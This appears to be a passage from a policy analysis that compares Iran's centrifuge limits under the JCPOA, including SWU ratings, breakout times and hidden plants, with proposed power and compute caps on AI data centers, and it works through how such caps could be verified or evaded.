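Analysts can combine these records to estimate how much work each centrifuge does. Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and colleagues (2015), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, did this for a period of about 94 days that ended in May 2015, two months before the JCPOA. Natanz produced 681 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in that time.

1. The gas contained about 460 kg of uranium.
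2. Albright and colleagues assumed an enrichment level of 3.5%, feed of 0.711% and tails of 0.4%. At these levels each kilogram of product takes 3.64 SWU, so the plant did about 1,675 SWU of work.
3. At the same pace, it would do about 6,500 SWU in a year.
4. Dividing by the 9,156 centrifuges in the working cascades gives 0.71 SWU per year for each machine.

Published ratings often come from such estimates. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, for instance, calculates some of its figures from output data in IAEA reports. But the result is sensitive to the percentage of U-235 in the tails, which Albright and colleagues took from older information. Iran fed 8,104 kg of natural uranium hexafluoride into the cascades, whereas their percentages require only about 6,800 kg. If all the extra gas had passed through the machines and left as tails, the tails would have contained about 0.455% U-235, and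 the rating would fall to 0.65. Some of it may instead have gone to tanks of rejected gas, which took up part of the plant's work in earlier years.

The estimate also reflects how the operator chose to run the plant. In the previous period, the average had been only 0.66, partly because Iran had not replaced as many broken IR-1s. During the talks, Iranian negotiators argued for using 0.6 in breakout calculations, while the Americans wanted 0.9 to 1.0. With the stock that the JCPOA eventually allowed, a one-year breakout time would permit about 7,400 machines at the Iranian figure but only about 4,450 to 4,950 at the American ones. Albright and colleagues say it is unknown why Iran left the machines broken, but a party that expects a capacity limit gains by making its equipment look weak.

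At some plants, the IAEA makes a related comparison between the separative work implied by the declared uranium and the plant's design capacity. If the 9,156 machines at Natanz could each have done 1 SWU per year, the declared product would not account for about 2,650 SWU of their annual capacity. That is roughly half the work needed to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. Poor machine performance could explain the whole gap, so inspectors needed seals, cameras and visits to the halls to rule out secret production.

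Dividing a plant's output by its number of centrifuges is less informative when the plant runs several models. In late 2021 Iran was feeding 28 cascades of IR-1s, six of IR-2ms and two of IR-4s at Natanz, and the plant produced 339 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 5% in 69 days, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021). An analyst cannot work out the rating of each model from that total alone. The method works better when the records cover cascades of a single model. From each of two cases in the IAEA's report of May 2025, the physicist Rob Goldston derived 912 SWU per year for a cascade of 175 IR-6s, which is about 5.2 SWU per machine.

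### The same three quantities at a data center

A data center also has a capacity, an output and a stock, though the third is an awkward fit.

| Quantity | Enrichment plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | SWU per year, from the number and model of centrifuges | Megawatts, with the number and model of chips |
| Output | Kilograms of product, and the SWU used to make it | Megawatt-hours used, and FLOP performed |
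| Stock | Enriched uranium | Trained models |

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour, so a 100 MW site uses 240,000 MWh in 100 days. In the earlier example of such a site, B200 chips using 8-bit numbers at 35% of their peak speed performed about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per MWh, and H100s about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. These figures correspond to SWU per machine in enrichment.

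Suppose a company declares that it used B200s for a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the rate above, the run should have taken about 200,000 MWh. If the meter shows 300,000 MWh, the chips may have run less efficiently than expected or served customers for part of the time. The extra 100,000 MWh could also have powered an undeclared run of 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. As at Natanz, an inspector would need some other way to see what the machines were doing.

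The comparison is weaker here because computing has no equivalent of uranium's material balance. Uranium-235 that enters a plant has to be somewhere, so a false figure for the product should produce a discrepancy elsewhere in the balance. In a data center, nearly all the electricity leaves the building as heat whatever the chips compute, and no ordinary measurement of a finished model reveals how many operations went into it. The FLOP figure therefore has to come from the developer's records or from the chips themselves.

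The chip mechanisms that Baker had in mind, which draw on research by Yonadav Shavit, might supply that figure. They could be modeled on the Hexapartite go/no-go test and report only whether a run had passed an agreed number of operations. Inspectors could also adapt the mailbox system by having developers commit to records of each run before learning which runs would be examined. Both ideas assume that inspectors can trust the reading. That assumption is easier to meet with centrifuges, where inspectors rely on physical properties of the gas that no operator can reprogram.

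Governments could track the stock of trained models by keeping a register. A model's file size depends on how many weights it contains and is a poor guide to how much computing produced them. Tests of what a model can do are the closest equivalent to measuring a sample of uranium, but they measure ability, which the developer may later improve. Models are also easy to copy, so counting the registered files would not establish how many exist.

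### A plant with idle machines

Capacity exceeds output when machines sit idle. In May 2024 the cascades that Iran was using could do about 19,000 SWU per year, and all its installed cascades could do about 34,500, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). Starting from natural uranium, the working machines would have needed about 104 days to do the 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity, while all the installed machines would have needed about 57. Counting only the working machines would therefore have overstated the warning time by about 80%. Iran could have done it much faster by starting from the enriched uranium it already had.

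Owners of AI chips currently have little reason to leave them idle, but a new power cap would create idle chips. If a treaty cut a 1,000 MW site full of B200s to 500 MW, half the chips might be switched off. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take the site about 17 days under the cap, or about eight days if the operator broke the rule and switched all the chips on.

Albright objected to Iran's stored centrifuges on the same grounds. Iran would have needed months to reinstall them, but chips left in their racks with power and cooling connected might be ready almost immediately. An agreement could require operators to remove surplus chips and store them under seal, as Iran had to store its centrifuges. It could also require that the site's grid connection and generators be unable to supply more than the permitted load, so that the operator would have to build new equipment before exceeding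 a megawatt limit. Either measure would need on-site inspectors as well as a meter.

### A run that lasts a year

A capacity limit does not cap the total work done over time. At 1 SWU per year each, the 5,060 IR-1s that the JCPOA allowed could do about 50,600 SWU of work in the ten years for which the machine limit applied, enough to produce about nine significant quantities from natural uranium. The machine limit alone would have let Iran do much of that work legally by stockpiling low-enriched uranium, which it could later enrich to weapons grade. The 300 kg stock limit prevented this.

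Suppose a developer uses a 100 MW site of B200s for one year-long training run and stays below the site's power cap every day. At the rate in the earlier example, the run would reach about 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs known in late 2025.

An annual energy allowance would be only a partial remedy, although utilities already measure megawatt-hours. With an allowance of 200,000 MWh, a site could perform only one run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. But 200,000 MWh over a year is an average load of 23 MW, so the allowance is a lower power cap with more freedom about when to use the power. Because the allowance renews each January, a developer could save a partly trained model in December and resume training in the new year.

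Limiting the size of a training run requires adding up all the FLOP used to train the model, through interruptions and across every site involved. An electricity meter cannot provide this total because it records the whole building's use and does not separate one model from another.

### Starting from a trained model

The partly trained model in that example resembles a cylinder of low-enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done and whoever holds either one can finish the rest quickly. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about 65% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

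Iran's production shows that the enrichment level of the feed can greatly change a plant's output. By early 2025 the country was producing about 35 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). It did so partly by feeding cascades with uranium already enriched to 20%. The Institute judged this rate unsustainable because Iran was using up its 20% stock. An estimate of Iran's capacity based on its monthly output of 60% material would have been far too high if it ignored the 20% feed.

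A developer who starts from an existing model gains a similar head start and can reuse the model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. That would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored, and about 24 minutes at the 100 MW site of B200s.

No inspection schedule could respond to that in time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, a demanding goal that inspectors can meet by visiting often. Enforcing a rule on further training at a large data center would require continuous monitoring of the computing work itself. Lowering the power cap would help very little, because even at 1 MW the same amount of training would take less than two days.

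### From a rate to a total

The breakout calculation can now include the stock:

minimum time = (work needed − work already in the stock) ÷ capacity

The 203 kg of uranium that the JCPOA allowed Iran to stockpile already contained a little over 950 SWU of work. Subtracting that work from the total needed leads to the 10.6 months calculated earlier.

The subtraction is valid because separative work is additive. For AI, the corresponding formula is

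minimum time = (FLOP needed − FLOP saved by starting from an existing model) ÷ (power × performance per watt)

Starting from an existing model may not save a developer the same number of FLOP that were used to train it. A model trained for one purpose may save a great deal of work on another, or almost none. Negotiators could calculate to within a few SWU how much enrichment work Iran's 203 kg of enriched uranium would save, but they would have to guess how much computation a trained model would save.

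A megawatt limit caps only the power in this formula. Combined with the chips' performance, it limits how many operations a site can perform each day. To limit how much training a model receives, an agreement would also need to cap the total FLOP used to train each model and set rules on which existing models developers may build on. Inspectors could enforce both only by following individual training runs, and a power limit attracts support largely because it seems to make that unnecessary.

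## Efficiency upgrades under a fixed limit

Efficiency upgrades can raise output under a cap on the number of centrifuges, just as they can under a cap on megawatts, because a better centrifuge does more separative work per year and still counts as one machine. Iran already had several better models in development in 2015, and much of the JCPOA's enrichment annex dealt with keeping them out of production. Iran later stopped observing those rules, so its record since then shows fairly directly what the rules had prevented.

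### Ratings on paper and in operation

Published ratings for a centrifuge may be claims by its owner, outside estimates of its theoretical output, or measurements from a working plant. Iran's own figures for the IR-1 varied with the argument it was making. In 2018, Henderson reported claims of up to 12 SWU per year for the newer models, without giving a figure for each design.

Most of the outside estimates below come from the Institute for Science and International Security, which relied on unnamed officials. It found that the IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges reached about 80% of their theoretical output in production cascades, which implies theoretical outputs of about 4.6 and 4.8.

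| Model | Iranian claims | Outside estimates | Observed in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.66 in the talks; 1.3 in practice and 2 nominal, by Salehi's account | About 2 for the Pakistani P-1 | 0.43–0.99 in 2007–2011; 0.71 in 2015 |
| IR-2m | Similar to the IR-4 | 4 for the Pakistani P-2; about 4.6 in theory | 3.7 in a full cascade |
| IR-4 | Similar to the IR-2m | About 4.8 in theory | 3.8 in a full cascade |
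| IR-6 | Up to 12 for the newer designs as a group | 8.1 in theory; 6.5 expected in a full cascade | 6.8 in early tests; about 5.2 in full cascades in 2025 |
| IR-8 | Up to 12 for the newer designs as a group | 16.2 in theory; 13 expected in a full cascade | No production figure |

The IR-6 suggests that the middle column's figures may be too high. In 2016 the Institute expected 6.5 SWU per year from each machine in a full cascade, but Goldston calculates only about 5.2 from 2025 production data. The IR-8 figures are even less reliable, because Iran had not yet put uranium through the machine when the Institute wrote.

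If the JCPOA had limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges without naming a model, the breakout time would have depended on which model Iran installed. The next table uses the 4,450 SWU calculated earlier for one significant quantity under the JCPOA's stock limit.

| 5,060 machines of this model | Assumed output per machine | Capacity per year | Minimum breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1.0 SWU | 5,060 SWU | 10.6 months |
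| IR-2m | 3.7 SWU | 18,700 SWU | 2.9 months |
| IR-4 | 3.8 SWU | 19,200 SWU | 2.8 months |
| IR-6 | 5.2 SWU | 26,300 SWU | 2.0 months |
| IR-8 | 13 SWU, never demonstrated | 65,800 SWU | 25 days |

Even the IR-2m, which Iran had already installed by the thousand, would have returned breakout time to roughly its pre-deal level.

### How the JCPOA kept better machines out

The rule that only IR-1s could enrich uranium applied to production. Separate rules limited research, because a state that has fully tested a better centrifuge can install it quickly once it decides to ignore the limit.

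For ten years, the annex published by the EEAS allowed Iran to test only listed centrifuge models, and only in ways that did not accumulate enriched uranium. Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades through welded pipes, and the IAEA checked that operators could not draw off either one. Engineers could learn how a machine performed, but each test ended with natural uranium again. Iran had to do all tests with uranium at the pilot plant at Natanz.

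The number of machines in each test was also limited. The Institute's account of Iran's long-term plan fills in some of the steps.

| Model | Tests with uranium allowed in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| IR-2m | None |
| IR-4 | One machine, and a cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One machine |
| IR-6 | Single machines, then groups of roughly 10 and 20; up to 30 from mid-2024 |
| IR-8 | A year of tests without uranium, then 1, 3, roughly 10 and roughly 20 machines; up to 30 from mid-2024 |

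A production cascade of these centrifuges has around 170 machines, so the largest permitted test was less than a fifth of full size. Iran had been running one cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s at the pilot plant, and it had to take both apart and put the machines in monitored storage. The Belfer guide's chapter *Uranium* says the point of the rule was to stop Iran from experimenting with advanced machines at production scale.

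Iranian engineers could model new centrifuge designs on computers, including at universities, but needed the Joint Commission's approval before building a prototype for testing. Inspectors also kept an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, two hard-to-make centrifuge components, and monitored the equipment that produced them. That monitoring was to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on the number of centrifuges.

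The rules had weak points. The Institute noted that the text did not appear to stop Iran from developing a faster IR-4, which would have benefited Iran under the formula for years 11 to 13, with its floor of 2,500 machines. The annex also limited manufacturing to what was "consistent" with Iran's plan but did not define that word. By August 2016 Iran seemed to be making more components than it needed for replacements.

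Still, the delay could have been long. Henderson wrote in 2018 that a new centrifuge design typically takes as long as ten years to reach production, and may not work even then.

### What Iran installed from September 2019

Iran announced in September 2019 that it would no longer observe any of the research limits. Progress was slow at first. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2021) counted two cascades of IR-2ms, or 348 machines, operating in the main hall at Natanz by early 2021.

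A law that Iran passed in December 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, required 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months and 1,000 IR-6s by the end of 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's updated fact sheet (2022), by November 2021 Iran was running 1,044 IR-2ms and 348 IR-4s at Natanz but had installed only 189 IR-6s at Fordow. The IR-2m target was probably easier to meet because Iran already had more than 1,100 of those centrifuges in storage.

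Installation then sped up sharply. The Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges in its *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) and nearly 13,355 in its *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). The total grew by about 660 machines, or nearly four cascades, a month over those nine months.

Inspectors made the last full count before the war in late May 2025, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists the results by site and model. Its entries add up to 125 full cascades, 83 of them with advanced machines. The capacities in the next table assume 174 machines per cascade and the observed outputs from the first table, with 1 SWU per year for the IR-1.

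| Model | Full cascades installed | Approximate capacity per year |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 42 | 7,300 SWU |
| IR-2m | 40 | 25,800 SWU |
| IR-4 | 24 | 15,900 SWU |
| IR-6 | 18 | 16,300 SWU |
| IR-4 and IR-6 mixed | 1 | 700 SWU |
| Total | 125 | 66,000 SWU |

The total capacity was about 13 times what the JCPOA allowed. Iran had about 4.3 times the 5,060 machines in the agreement, and the average machine did about three times as much work. The IR-1s made up a third of the cascades but only about a ninth of the capacity. Iran was feeding uranium into 102 of the 125 cascades, so its actual output was below capacity.

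If the JCPOA had limited only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have filled the 5,060 permitted places in May 2025 with all its IR-6s and some of its IR-4s. By these figures, their combined capacity would have been about 23,600 SWU per year, with a breakout time of a little over two months.

Iran was about to make this kind of upgrade at Fordow. On June 12, 2025, it told the IAEA that it would replace the six IR-1 cascades in one part of the plant with IR-6s. At 5.2 SWU per year each, 1,044 IR-6s would do about 5,400 SWU per year, more than all the IR-1s that the JCPOA had allowed at Natanz.

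Iran had made almost no progress with the IR-8, however. In May 2025 it was testing only one with uranium. The JCPOA's schedule would have allowed up to 30 by then, so the model was held back by technical trouble or a decision to concentrate on the IR-6, not by the research limits.

Israel attacked the next day, June 13, and the United States joined in. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the strikes destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, which has the same title as its May report, satellite images show that the strikes also hit centrifuge workshops at Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan.

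Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it had in reserve. Inspectors lost access to centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, and Iran removed the remaining JCPOA cameras in June 2022. The IAEA has said it will not be able to reconstruct the missing record of machines and components.

### The 2015 terms with 2025 machines

An agreement that restored the 2015 limits would not restore the 2015 breakout time. In May 2026, when American and Iranian negotiators were discussing a deal with no enrichment and no stock of enriched uranium, Matthew Sharp of the Strategic Simplicity blog modeled how much shorter it would be. In his model, Iran first accumulates 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67%, then enriches it to produce 25 kg at 90%. Throughout the breakout, it keeps installing new cascades of about 170 machines, each of which starts work the month after installation.

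1. **The 2015 terms in 2015.** Iran starts with 5,000 SWU per year and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium, and adds two cascades of IR-1s a month. It has the 1,000 kg at the end of the seventh month, and the whole process takes the nine months to a year already described.
2. **The 2015 terms now.** The starting point is identical, but Iran adds six cascades a month of machines that each do 6 SWU per year. It reaches 1,000 kg in just over three months, and the whole process takes four to five.
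3. **Zero machines and zero stock.** Iran starts from nothing, at the same rate of installation. This adds about two months, for a total of six or seven.

In the second case, Iran stays within the limit on machines, keeping 5,000 IR-1s as agreed, until the dash begins. The better centrifuges affect breakout time only because Iran can make and install them. Each month of installation adds about 6,100 SWU per year of capacity, compared with 340 in the first case.

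In *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sharp and Nate Swanson write that Iran's best centrifuges in June 2025 were roughly six times as efficient as those it had in 2015. That ratio fits a comparison with the IR-1, but Iran also had the IR-2m in 2015, and its best 2025 centrifuges were closer to one and a half times as efficient as that model.

Sharp lists most of the model's weaknesses himself. The 2025 installation rate may have depended on a stockpile that no longer exists, the strikes damaged the factories, and Iran may be short of raw materials. He also assumes that Iran does the last step in one go with wasteful 1.5% tails, and he counts new machines a little late, which makes his time estimates slightly too long.

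The installation rate matters most. Iran added nearly four cascades a month on average between May 2024 and February 2025, but IAEA figures show an increase of only seven in the following quarter, or a little over two a month. The next table repeats Sharp's arithmetic at several rates. Its times are somewhat shorter than his because, for simplicity, the calculation has Iran switching all its machines to the last stage at once.

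| New cascades per month | Output per machine | 2015 terms | Zero machines, zero stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 SWU | 8.3 months | 20.7 months |
| 6 | 1 SWU | 6.6 months | 12.1 months |
| 2 | 6 SWU | 5.5 months | 8.8 months |
| 4 | 6 SWU | 4.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 6 | 6 SWU | 3.8 months | 5.3 months |

Better machines alone shorten breakout time under the 2015 terms from 8.3 months to 5.5, and faster installation alone shortens it to 6.6. If Iran installed two cascades a month, a deal that left it with no centrifuges or enriched uranium would give about as much warning as the JCPOA did. Sharp's conclusion that no limits on machines and stock can match the JCPOA holds only if Iran can still install more than two advanced cascades a month. After the strikes it may not be able to, but a government would be unwise to rely on that while inspectors are shut out of the factories. Using 5.2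 SWU instead of 6 changes the fastest case by only about a week.

The Arms Control Association has moved closer to Sharp's view. In its 2022 fact sheet, it wrote that the knowledge Iran had gained might only slightly affect the 12-month breakout time, because the IAEA would immediately detect any attempt to reinstall advanced machines. The association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* calls the 2015 agreement "no longer a viable framework", partly because of that knowledge.

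Sharp and Swanson want a new deal to cover centrifuge production and storage and to restore factory inspections. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a blog post about their article, points out that the JCPOA addressed both subjects and that the Trump administration had mentioned neither.

### Ten years of better chips

Chips improve without anyone breaking an agreement, because chipmakers compete to sell faster and more efficient ones. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every nine months, while their power needs had doubled every year. These rates imply that performance per watt rose by a factor of about 1.25 a year.

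Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips taken on their own had improved faster, by about 1.4 times a year. The chips in the earlier 100 MW example improved more slowly, by about one and a half times over the roughly two years from H100s to B200s, or about 1.2 times a year.

The whole-system figure is the relevant one for a power cap, since servers, networks and cooling draw power too. The table compounds all three rates over a ten-year cap, the same length as the JCPOA's planned limit on centrifuges. It starts with a 100 MW site of B200s, which takes 83 days to perform the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of the largest training runs known in late 2025.

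| Yearly gain in performance per watt | Computing at 100 MW after 5 years | After 10 years | Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 13 days |
| 1.25 times | 3.1 times | 9.3 times | 9 days |
| 1.4 times | 5.4 times | 29 times | 3 days |

If chips become 1.25 times as efficient each year, they will take about eight years to match the sixfold gain that Sharp and Swanson report for Iran's centrifuges. A 23 MW cap would stretch this run to a year on B200s. After ten years of these gains, the cap would have to fall to about 2.5 MW to have the same effect.

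These projections could be too high or too low. Gains in performance per watt may slow as transistors approach physical limits. But a power cap would push toward faster gains, because electricity would become the scarce input and customers would pay more for efficient chips. Neither rate includes better algorithms, which reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability.

### Remedies and what they cost

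Negotiators could respond by freezing the permitted model, counting in a unit that reflects performance, lowering the ceiling each year, or restricting research. The JCPOA froze the model and restricted research for ten years, and would then have moved to something close to a performance-based count. The next table applies each remedy to a 100 MW data center, assuming that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.25 each year.

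| Rule | Power use after 10 years | Computing after 10 years | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100 MW cap | 100 MW | 9.3 times the original | The meter |
| Constant cap, today's chips only | 100 MW | Roughly the original | The meter and the chip models |
| Performance-weighted count | 11 MW | The original | The number and model of chips |
| Cap that falls 20% a year | 11 MW | The original, if the forecast is right | The meter |
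| Research limits that hold | 100 MW | Depends on how far they slow progress | Chip designers and factories |

**Freezing the model** is the simplest option to write down, but owners pay for the wasted electricity every year. After ten years, a site restricted to today's chips would use about nine times as much energy per operation as a site with the chips available then. Iran accepted a similar inefficiency with the IR-1, a centrifuge that broke down often and did a small fraction of the work of its successors, but Iran had more than 13,000 stored machines to use as spares. A data center could not rely on spares for long unless a factory kept making chips that nobody else wanted.

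Under a freeze, operators could also get more computing from the same chips. Raising the share of peak performance the chips achieve from 35% to 50% would give 43% more computing. The JCPOA guarded against equivalent gains from centrifuges with its measurements of the IR-1, and an AI agreement would need something similar.

**A performance-weighted count** avoids the waste. SWU provides such a count for centrifuges, and total processing performance, the measure in the withdrawn American export rule, could do so for chips. The 68,400 H100s in a 100 MW site have about as much total processing performance as 27,100 B200s. An owner who switched to the B200s would cut the site's power use to about 68 MW and have a lower electricity bill.

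If governments had written the export rule's limit of about 50,000 H100s as 73 MW, and performance per watt had risen by 1.25 times a year, it would have allowed the equivalent of about 465,000 H100s after ten years. A limit on total processing performance would still have allowed the equivalent of about 50,000.

Total processing performance has a clear advantage over SWU as a treaty unit because anyone can calculate it from a chip's specifications, whereas Iranian and American officials could not agree on an IR-1 centrifuge's output. But the calculation ignores memory speed, the links between chips and the share of peak performance that a developer achieves, so designers could improve all three without raising a chip's score. The score also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. If developers learned to train in 4 bits on chips built for it, operations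 per second could double again with no change in the score.

The larger burden is inspection, because someone has to count and identify the chips, which a power meter cannot do. The meter would still be a useful check, because a site that declared 27,100 B200s but regularly drew 100 MW would have to account for the extra power.

**A falling ceiling** still relies mainly on the power meter. If chip efficiency were expected to improve by 1.25 times a year, a 100 MW cap would drop to 80 MW after one year, 33 MW after five and 11 MW after ten. The site's computing would stay constant only if the forecast were right. If chips improved by 1.4 times a year instead, the site would have about three times its original computing after a decade, and at 1.2 times a year it would have a third less. Regulators could correct the rate at regular intervals, as Iran's plan provided for its centrifuges.

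Owners who kept their old chips would lose computing capacity every year, and would have to buy new ones to maintain it. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, filling the original 100 MW site would have cost roughly $2 billion in chips alone, so replacing them would be expensive. The site would also end the decade with a 100 MW grid connection and permission to use only 11 MW of it, so regulators would have to require the removal of transformers and cooling equipment as the limit fell. The JCPOA offers no precedent for a limit that tightens over time. Its limits relaxed from year 9 onward, and Iran probably would not have agreed to the reverse.

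Limits on research address the cause of efficiency gains, and in Iran they worked from January 2016 to September 2019. Their effect ended when Iran stopped complying, because engineers' knowledge cannot be removed the way machines can be stored or dismantled. Limits on chip research would be easier to monitor than the centrifuge rules were, because few companies are involved, but they would do much wider damage. Much of the gain in performance per watt comes from smaller transistors, which phone and laptop chips also use, so governments would have to either slow the whole industry or leave that source of improvement unrestricted.

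The performance-weighted count looks like the best of these for AI, mainly because ordinary users would keep the energy savings. It would still cover only the chips that inspectors can find. In Sharp's second case, Iran's breakout time is short because it has machines outside the agreed plant when the dash begins. A country with a warehouse of new chips would be in a similar position.

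## Undeclared enrichment plants and undeclared data centers

A country with uncounted chips would still need a building to run them in, just as a country with uncounted centrifuges needs a plant. A limit on declared sites therefore works only if other governments would notice the undeclared ones in time. Iran built two enrichment plants in secret, and the IAEA does not know the location of a third, which Iran has declared.

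### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near the town of Natanz. IAEA inspectors first saw the site in February 2003. They found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls under construction with room for some 50,000 more.

Iran's reporting rules at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before uranium arrived, so it could build one in secret without breaking them. It did break them by secretly testing centrifuges with uranium at a Tehran workshop. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples there in August 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

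Western governments already knew about the second plant, Fordow, when Iran declared it to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, while it was still under construction. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had followed the project for years, and that Iran had probably declared it because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

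Iran had designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. At 1 SWU per year each, the plant would have needed 49 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67%, it could have produced a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in four to eight months, depending on the tails assay.

Routine inspections found neither plant, but both became known before they had enriched any uranium, because digging and equipping underground halls takes years and involves many people.

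### The plant at Isfahan

On June 12, 2025, Iran announced the upgrade at Fordow and declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day. In its report of November 13, 2026, the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, though one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

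Satellite images have not settled the question. Interfax's *МАГАТЭ неизвестно расположение и состояние четвертого иранского объекта по обогащению урана*, a Russian story on the same report, mentions images of regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The traffic shows that somebody is using the tunnels, but not what for.

The agency also cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. In the three months before the November report, they visited only the Bushehr power station, twice. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted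 declared material. In an earlier document, described in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the IAEA acknowledged that it did not know whether Iran had stopped enriching.

With the missing stock, a much smaller hidden plant would matter. Goldston calculated that a single cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges has a capacity of 912 SWU per year. At that rate, it could on paper turn 60% uranium into one significant quantity in three and a half to seven weeks. Even at Holdren's upper figure of 150 kWh per SWU, the cascade would draw about 16 kW, enough to power about 11 H100s in a data center.

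Other governments know that Iran is withholding information, but that has not restored inspectors' access. After an attack, Iran must send the IAEA a special report on its nuclear material. Iran replied in November 2025 that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials think the traces may come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* notes that Russia and China can veto any penalty. Iran's ambassador said that military strikes had made safe inspections "materially impossible".

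### Why the JCPOA followed the parts and the uranium

Power lines helped American analysts study the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, but they would rarely reveal a centrifuge plant, which can make a significant quantity each year on less than 0.1 MW. A centrifuge plant also gives off little heat and needs no large substation or cooling towers, and its cascades fit in a modest hall that a state can put underground. The particles that centrifuges release are the best physical evidence, but inspectors have to know roughly where to swab for them.

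The JCPOA's negotiators responded by having inspectors track what a hidden plant would need. For 25 years the IAEA was to monitor all the uranium concentrate that Iran mined or bought, and it was also to keep an inventory of Iran's centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. For ten years Iran had to buy sensitive nuclear equipment through a channel that the other parties and the Security Council supervised. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert centrifuge parts and several tons of uranium past inspectors, or set up a second, hidden chain of mines and workshops.

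If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, the agreement gave Iran and the other parties up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access. Critics thought this was too long. The delay was less serious for enrichment than it would be for computing, because uranium particles are hard to remove, as Iran's renovated workshop had shown. In 24 days a hidden 10 MW data center full of B200s could perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its owner could then copy the model elsewhere and erase the machines.

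Supply-chain monitoring has to be continuous. The IAEA's records of Iranian centrifuge production have a gap that began more than four years before Iran declared the Isfahan plant, so the agency cannot tell from them how many centrifuges the plant might hold.

### Data centers from 1 MW to 1,000 MW

Large data centers are much easier to find than centrifuge plants, because they draw far more power and give off far more heat. The next table compares four sizes. The floor areas assume about 1,625 W per square meter, the average for very large American data centers in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). The last column assumes B200s running at 35% of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, as before.

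| Facility power | Floor area | Power supply | Cooling | Visibility from space | Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 600 m² | Ordinary commercial connection | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel | Looks like other buildings | 23 years |
| 10 MW | 6,200 m² | Often an existing substation | Cooling towers or large chillers | About the smallest that researchers have reliably recognized | 2.3 years |
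| 100 MW | 62,000 m² | Its own substation and power lines | Long rows of cooling equipment | Plain, especially during construction | 83 days |
| 1,000 MW | 620,000 m² | Several substations, often gas turbines | Cooling equipment across a whole campus | Unmistakable | 8 days |

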